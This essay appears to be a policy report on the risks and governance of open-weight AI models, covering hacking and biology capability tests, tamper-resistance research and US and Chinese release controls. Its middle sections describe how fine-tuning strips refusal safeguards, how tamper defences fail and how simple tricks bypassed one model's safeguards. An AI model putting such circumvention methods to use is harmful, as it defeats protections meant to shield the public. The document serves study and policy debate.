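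*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published at the end of September, reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had first announced this ability in Mythos Preview in April. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models' results as close. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

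Anthropic's word alone would not be enough, because it sells closed models and could profit from restrictions on open ones. But CAISI had already concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result yet for an open model, and failed every attempt at the other ten. Irregular still placed it behind the leading closed models.

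In these evaluations, each new open model since June has been better at hacking than the one before. The ability to write complete exploits became publicly available about five months after Anthropic first announced it. This is a large change from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues saw little added risk, but the change from K3 to GLM-5.3, published a few weeks later, is much smaller.

### Biological weapons

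The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. A person with no training could therefore get expert advice at every stage of making a dangerous virus, though that doesn't mean they would succeed.

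Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues. Neither found that language models gave people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle. An attacker also has to obtain materials, grow organisms and keep them alive, and much of that work requires manual skill.

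*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

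This is the most direct evidence available, and it is moderately reassuring about the models of that time. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, which would matter because a single success could kill many people. The models are also more than a year old, and the best open models now outperform them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Open models have weaker safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

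Anthropic said that it couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Shortly afterwards, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that he expected open models above this level of capability to cause many deaths "in expectation", an average that includes a small chance of a very large attack.

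Even so, Greenblatt was not convinced that people should campaign against releasing open models yet. Open models let outside researchers study how AI systems misbehave and let the public see what AI can do. Greenblatt thought this could reduce the even larger danger of people losing control of much more powerful AI, but that the harms of release would outweigh the benefits as models became more capable.

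The argument requires accepting a fairly concrete risk of mass killing in return for a benefit that is very hard to measure. Anyone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, or doubts that open weights do much to prevent it, has little reason to accept that trade. But the argument does show that an estimate of marginal risk can't decide the matter by itself, because two people could agree on the expected number of deaths and still disagree about whether to publish.

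### Harm that has already happened

The clearest documented harm from open models is sexual abuse through fake images. Kapoor and colleagues had listed several incidents by early 2024. The models involved were small, so a rule that covered only the most powerful models would not have prevented any of these incidents.

For hacking, there is much more evidence of ability and interest than of damage. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers were discussing GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums soon after its release. The discussions show that criminals had noticed the model, but not that anyone had used it in a successful attack.

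Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that experience so far contradicted the warnings. GLM-5.3 had roughly the abilities that made people so afraid of Mythos Preview, and its weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, with more attacks but no disaster.

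A wave of serious security flaws and reported hacks then followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and said "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult adjustment across the software industry. Lambert also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

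Lambert's best evidence that a model's dangerous abilities do not lead directly to harm is an experiment at Epoch AI. Staff there used GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, to build a website that could steal files from the computers of visitors using the Firefox browser. But a criminal would still have to put the site online, get people to visit it before Firefox fixed the flaw, and find something valuable in the stolen files. Defenders would have a chance to stop the attack at each stage.

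A lack of reported attacks is nevertheless weak evidence that there were none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out in its section on open-weight models that people can use these models where nobody monitors them. A victim may discover the break-in months later and rarely learns which tools the attacker used. Equally, the October attacks can't count against open models unless investigators find that the attackers used one. Two months of experience with GLM-5.3 rule out little beyond immediate collapse.

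### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Software companies look for the same flaws that attackers do, so they can fix them. Fasano and colleagues are worried about GLM-5.3, but they agree that its abilities can help defenders too.

Kapoor and colleagues describe one natural advantage of attackers, who need to find only one usable flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders know their own systems better. They can read the source code, check their records for signs of a break-in, and test a program before anyone else has it. A company that fixes a flaw in a widely used program protects every customer who installs the update.

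Supporters of open release argue that defenders can use these advantages only if they have good models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this case for GLM-5.3, saying that smaller defenders need open tools. Closed developers usually give their best hacking models to organisations they have approved, and a small company or a volunteer who maintains a program may never be approved. Lambert believes for similar reasons that open models help balance attack and defence.

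On the other side, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models this good at hacking would speed up the threat. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has since called for more open American models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for caution, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). All three men's companies have money at stake.

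The main argument for caution is that people repair software flaws slowly. A model can find a flaw in an hour, but somebody then has to check the finding, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack users who haven't updated. If a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, giving it to everyone at once favours attackers, at least for a while. The October disclosures suggest that flaws are already being found faster than they are repaired. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

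Defenders therefore gain a lot from having the best models first. UK AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time". The clearest example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which from April gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 gave everyone similar abilities. Otherwise, users of GLM-5.3 could have found some of those flaws.

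The number needs some care, because flaws that have been found may not have been fixed yet. The head start also helped only the organisations Anthropic chose and the people who rely on their software. It would have helped more if Anthropic had given more defenders early access, or if governments had paid for the repairs. By comparison, Z.ai's two weeks of checks were long enough to test the model but left the rest of the world far too little time to prepare.

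Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open model probably depends on the target. The makers of a browser or a large cloud service can scan new code with the latest closed model before they publish it, and by the time an open model catches up, they may have removed most of the flaws it could find. A hospital gets no such protection for ten-year-old equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. An open model makes these neglected systems easier to break into, and a longer delay before open release would help only if somebody used the time to replace them. Averaging over all attackers and defenders hides this difference, which may be why both sides of the debate over open release can point to convincing examples.

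A few months help defenders much less against biological weapons than against hacking. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but people have to develop, test, manufacture and administer a vaccine, and they may not know which disease to prepare for. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders could be in place sooner, but making it reliable would require new rules in many countries. Defenders can therefore reasonably plan around a gap of four to seven months for hacking, but protection against biological weapons has to depend more on the decision about release.

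## Can safeguards survive once anyone can change the model?

No developer has yet made a model that stays safe whatever people do to its weights. If one did, deciding whether to publish the model would be much easier. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and most defences against it have failed when outsiders tested them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, at least for biology, but in the models tested so far, a skilled person could restore the knowledge for less than $100 in computing. Leaving out hacking material has achieved much less.

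### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. If the pretraining text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. The developer then uses a far smaller set of examples to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This later training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who describe this later training as a "wrapper" on top of the model's underlying abilities.

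Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards. This costs very little compared with training the model and need not damage its other abilities. One person can do it and share the result with others. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of advanced open models.

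Some users weaken the safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests. A hospital that adapts a model to its own medical notes could weaken the safeguards without noticing.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Some methods simulate removal attempts during training and adjust the weights to make those attempts less effective. Others, known as unlearning, try to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. Circuit breaking tries to disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, so that someone who removes its refusals still gets little useful information about them.

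These defences tend to do well in their inventors' tests but badly in other people's. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in other teams' tests even the best have lasted only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples. One reason is that inventors usually train a model against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose one outside that range.

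Hossain and colleagues built a common test to settle such disagreements. They subjected 21 open models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering and tried many settings for each. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost those abilities is little use to a criminal.

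All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on them. An undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights reached 0.88. A defence called TAR lowered this to 0.76, but even before any attack it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Few developers would accept that loss for so little protection.

The team itself also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack; on one model, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training may therefore be worth having against careless users, even if it does not stop determined ones.

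Most of the models in these experiments had 8 billion weights or fewer, but in preliminary runs, models with 32 and 70 billion were just as easy to tamper with. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about defences of this kind. These defences all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and it may be impossible to remove that knowledge thoroughly.

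### Leaving dangerous material out

A model trained without any text about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for fine-tuning to uncover. An attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable data and more training. O'Brien and colleagues, from UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI, tested how much protection this gives.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models saw all of the text, while others were trained after the team had removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons. A keyword filter cleared more than 90% of the documents for use. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which to drop, except in the strictest version, where the team dropped everything the keyword filter had flagged, which was over 8% of the documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the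 computing needed for training.

The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the test, but they did as well as the unfiltered models on subjects other than biology.

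The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered knowledge, so filtering protects well against accidental damage.

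However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in rented chips. The estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model, requirements that would rule out many of the novices people worry about. But a novice could download a model that someone more skilled had already retrained.

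Capabilities removed by filtering the training data may be harder to restore in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, a filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to match an unfiltered one on the unwanted subject. The trend is encouraging, but it may not hold for frontier models, which are over a thousand times larger.

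Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of filtering and what it takes to undo it on protein models, which are small specialised systems that biologists use to predict how proteins behave. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36% of that improvement on viral proteins but 99% of it on all others.

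Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, and the researchers think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. They concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. Controlling the data has some promise, because the models learned little about a family of viruses unless they had seen proteins from it. But most of the relevant protein data is already public.

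Another technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, and the developer removes that part before publishing the model. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this yields two models, one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The complete model would suit vaccine researchers, who need the knowledge that a filter removes.

Filtering also has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. Halving the text on a subject evidently doesn't remove a model's ability in it. Casper and colleagues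 complain that developers often do not disclose how much they filtered, so readers can't judge a model's safety well from a company's statement that it "filtered its data".

### Knowledge that arrives later

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions on biological threats from summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when they could see the right summary. Many AI systems can now search the web, so they can often find such documents without the user's help.

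O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a search engine can find the answer, because the user could have found it too. This is true of simple facts but less convincing for a long project in which a novice needs help understanding and applying the papers. Experts search their own field better than novices, so a model that knows no virology might also search it badly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

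Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the summaries. But no combination of defences in the study withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the documents. There was also no convincing evidence that mixing false information about biological threats into the training data improved on filtering alone.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem with hacking

Biology suits filtering relatively well because a model can do most office work without knowing any virology. Hacking is much harder to separate from useful skills. Finding a flaw and understanding why it is dangerous is much of the work of both fixing and exploiting it, and a model learns to do this mainly from ordinary code. Casper and colleagues still list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attack and defence.

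The best-known attempt to make a safeguard survive changes to the model is Moonshot's latest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the model, and that its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, K3, had scored 33%, so the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

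The removal differed from the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much additional training, so the removal can only have affected that later stage. The weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The scores also don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost 9.5 points.

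General training probably accounts for much of the improvement that remained. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of kinds of task, and it scored 65.7% on one coding test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed at simulated attacks, it was usually because it used time poorly, had trouble with tools or gave up too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. A model that overcomes these weaknesses while learning ordinary programming will be better at hacking, even with no further training on attacks.

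An independent test shows roughly how much danger remains. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

Moonshot still deserves some credit, because it accepted a lower score even though high scores sell models. The removal may have made some attacks impossible for people who use the model as published. It probably also made the model slightly less useful to defenders, and removing more would have hurt them more.

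### Testing the most dangerous version

A developer can't stop people from modifying an openly released model, but it can test what those changes could produce. Most safety tests measure how often the published version refuses harmful requests. In 2025, OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by training unreleased versions to be as dangerous as possible.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without harming its other abilities. Then they used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

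They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. A model reaches this level for biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Comparison | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused | Little or no gain |
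| Against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | Worse on every test where either model succeeded |
| Against people | Still below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No direct comparison |
| Against other open models | Slightly better overall | No direct comparison |

On the simulated networks, neither the hacking version nor o3 succeeded without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then published the weights.

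The test was much more informative than a count of refusals, but it could still have underestimated the danger. The team had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws to train on, and gave the model only basic tools. It also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which an attacker might do. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models it used for comparison, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overstated the danger its own model added.

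The reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and they urged developers to consider a model's total danger as well as its marginal risk.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its model by its own framework, without outside oversight. The objection is largely fair, although SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four of the biology tests, and outside experts gave feedback. Other developers have done less. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

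### What a regulator could ask to see

It is more reasonable for a regulator to ask what a model can do once its safeguards are gone than to ask the developer to prove that they will survive release. A regulator should not demand that proof, because no developer can provide it at present and the demand would amount to a ban on open release.

The developer could answer with a test like OpenAI's and state the budget, data and tools it assumed. A test with a budget in the millions of dollars shows what a well-funded group could do. A budget of a few hundred dollars, which smaller developers could afford, would still be useful because the attacks on filtered models cost less than that. The modified model should also have web access and relevant documents during the test, since a filtered model can look much safer without them.

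Evaluators should compare the results with those of the best open models already available, after similar modification, to estimate marginal risk. They should also compare the results with a fixed level of danger, so that small increases in risk cannot pile up unnoticed. Because attackers' methods improve after release, a model that only just passes should count as a doubtful case.

A developer that relies on filtering could report what it removed, how much, and at which stage of training. It should also report how much money, time and data its testers needed to restore the ability. A regulator has to announce this requirement early, because filtering for pretraining happens before the most expensive part of the work. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed. A company that first hears of the requirement a month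 before publication can do little more than Moonshot did.

Outside testers should be able to repeat the most important tests directly on the weights. They need secure access and enough time to do this, and a staged release can provide both. The developer first offers the model to a limited group or as a closed service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's servers during this period, but that makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld part.

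If a developer tests a modified version of its model and finds it too dangerous, more refusal training won't solve the problem. The developer would have to retrain the model without the dangerous material, publish a weaker one, or keep the weights private. Whether such tests should be compulsory, and for which models, is a separate question.

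## Who decides today whether a model is published?

The company that trained a model nearly always decides whether to publish it. The US government has so far not interfered with open releases, although in June 2026 it forced one company to take two closed models offline. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has let them continue. In October it began requiring exporters to register some transfers of technology abroad, and it proposed new controls on AI exports.

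### Why companies publish or hold back

A company that makes its money by selling access to a model has little reason to give the weights away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in this position with their best models, as Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) explains.

Publishing makes more sense for a company that needs attention or has something else to sell. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's success showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release can attract investors and talented staff. Developers who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may also buy Alibaba's cloud services. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, compares free weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese telecoms firms once entered poorer countries. A free model does help its maker find customers,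 but they can run the same weights on another company's servers, so the article goes too far in arguing that the weights are useless without the technology around them.

Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) was tracking in September, 51% were open in some form. Companies often change their minds about how open to be. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and then published gpt-oss. Meta, long the best-known American supporter of open release, kept Muse Spark closed. It promised to open the model later but had not done so by early September. Moonshot chose a stricter licence for K3 than for K2, while Alibaba moved to a looser one. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) covers Baidu, which switched from closed models to open ones.

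A promise like Meta's is worth less than it sounds. A company that waits until it has built a better model loses much less income by publishing the old one, and users get a model that is no longer at the frontier. Meta has also published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device. It can do both and still keep its most valuable weights private.

### What safety policies add

Some developers have written down when they would consider a model too dangerous to publish. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI followed its own framework when it tested gpt-oss.

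These policies can make a company more careful, but the company still decides how much danger is acceptable, chooses the tests, judges the results, and can rewrite the policy. Laws in the EU and some US states now require large developers to publish safety policies, but none of those laws requires them to get approval before releasing a model.

Anthropic responded to the dispute over K3 that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". Many supporters of open release would agree, but somebody has to decide which models have dangerous capabilities. Companies that sell closed models have a financial interest in that decision, and so do companies that have just spent heavily on a model they want to publish.

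### Are developers retreating from openness?

Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that people should stop assuming competitive open models will always exist. According to a Bloomberg report from November 2026, Alibaba launched its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, as a rival to the best American models without releasing the weights. This supports Alderson's argument less than it seems to, because it was not a change of policy. Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while publishing many other Qwen models. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo came out the same autumn, both with open weights.

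There is no general retreat from open release yet, but the supply of strong open models depends on a few companies, and any of them could keep its next model closed without asking anyone.

The clearest sign of a possible retreat is the Chinese government's draft export controls. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described them as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. In July, Chinese officials consulted three companies, including Alibaba, about restricting foreign access to advanced models. Alibaba has obvious commercial reasons to keep Qwen4-Max closed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those were the only reasons.

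### Washington: from monitoring to voluntary review

The US government first studied the question in detail in 2024. That February, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments on models with widely available weights. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, the think-tank researcher Caleb Withers (2024) suggested that rising costs and growing secrecy might make open models fall further behind closed ones. The gap has since narrowed, at least in hacking, according to the UK AI Security Institute's measurements.

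In its July 2024 report, the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models of the time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, judge it against set criteria, and be ready to act if the danger grew.

This advice was sensible in 2024, when researchers could show little marginal risk from open models. But monitoring protects people only if someone can act on what it reveals. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has done much of the monitoring since then. It and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before release, but neither could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the model.

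In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted every model whose weights were already public, because officials judged that the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. By May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, expected the Trump administration to repeal the whole rule. The Commerce Department soon announced that it would not enforce the rule.

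President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead asks companies to voluntarily show powerful new models to the government before releasing them. Officials had finished the framework for these reviews by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The White House discussed the framework with technology companies the next day.

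Three people familiar with the framework then told Politico that it would not apply to open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the reviews would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework.

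There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The best American closed models usually gain new abilities first, so reviewing them gives the government the earliest warning. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, and they have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme.

But the exemption also means that the government looks most closely at the releases that are easiest to undo. Open models trail closed ones by months, which could justify a quicker review for them, or none for small ones, but doesn't justify exempting an open model that comes close to the frontier. Until the White House publishes the text, nobody outside the discussions can check whether the exemption goes that far, or whether it would cover OpenAI if it published its best model.

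### The order against Anthropic

The same administration had already used compulsion. In early June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. It had lifted the controls by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Lawfare described the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it.

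Export-control law lets the department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives officials wide discretion and exempts their decisions from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review. Officials can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but the act is poorly suited to settling questions of general policy.

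It is also hard to use against open models. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, China's open-weight strategy exploits, among other things, the lack of US legal tools for regulating published weights. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare treats both announcements as responses to the American order. Training a model like GLM-5.2 takes far longer than a day, so the order can only have influenced the timing and the advertising. But it gave Z.ai a good argument, because foreign customers had just seen Washington cut off a closed American model.

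American officials have more power over who uses open models in the United States. Semafor reported in July that they could designate Chinese models a supply-chain risk. This would limit the models' use by companies that do business with the government, but the weights would remain available to everyone else.

### Beijing's unused power

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It is unclear why it hasn't, and how long it will keep allowing them to publish.

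President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, within days of K3's announcement, and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". In Webster's reading, Xi left the balance between openness and security undecided, though some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks. Openness was the first of four points in the speech, and the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on development and security together, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI requires the state to give them equal weight. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed.

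Reports from the same month support Webster. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release.

Open release benefits the Chinese state by spreading Chinese technology, earning goodwill and putting pressure on American companies' prices. Cheung and Wang add that it gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Webster infers from the government's inaction that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is plausible, but officials may also have had no reliable way to measure the risk.

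Webster thinks the Communist Party would be more likely to close the models if one threatened Chinese computer systems than if dissidents could use them to organise. Some people expect dissidents' use to prompt a closure, but Webster thinks this unlikely because Chinese internet users have to verify their identities, the authorities monitor the large platforms, and the best models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars.

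GLM-5.3, which could write complete exploits without help, reached the public soon after Webster wrote this on 17 August. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can create and modify malicious software by themselves. The sequence fits Webster's second explanation. Rivalry with Washington is another possible explanation, and the ministry had been discussing restrictions since at least July, before GLM-5.3's release.

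### What the October draft would change

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions. This catalogue, the Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), leaves the review procedure for restricted technologies to other laws. A draft update would add 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones, including some outside AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The draft also targets top-ranked general models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

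Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid connection. The controls would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or installs it on servers abroad. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, shut down models that customers could reach only online. China's distinction matches the danger better, because only copies of a model are impossible to recall. It would also protect online access, the part of the business that brings in money.

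The draft is fairly lenient towards open releases, though. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that they would receive licences automatically and that technology already public would fall outside the controls. Much will depend on how officials treat a model that is both open and top-ranked, such as K3.1 Pro. Cheung and Wang had predicted in August that Beijing would let companies publish basic models freely, review frontier models for security and confine the most sensitive to domestic use. The draft could develop into such a system, but licences granted automatically do not yet involve a security review.

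Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out. Within about a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and licensing abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. One start-up founder told the service's reporters that smaller companies had previously had to guess what the law allowed, and had held back abroad to be safe. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV had assured companies that they could continue "as usual". Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, while the ministries were still taking comments.

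So the releases continue, but the government now has a procedure it could tighten. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke also concluded in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply.

### Who answers to the public?

A decision-maker answers to the public if people can see the reasons for a decision, contest it, and remove those responsible.

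| Decision-maker | Can people see the reasons? | Can they contest the decision? | Can they remove those responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Only what the company or the law makes public | They can protest, switch supplier or sue after harm | No, unless they control enough shares |
| White House, on voluntary review | Not in full while the framework is secret | They cannot comment on a text they have not seen | Yes, through elections |
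| US Commerce Department, on Anthropic's models | In outline | Courts have little power to review export controls, but Congress can change the law | Indirectly, by electing a new president |
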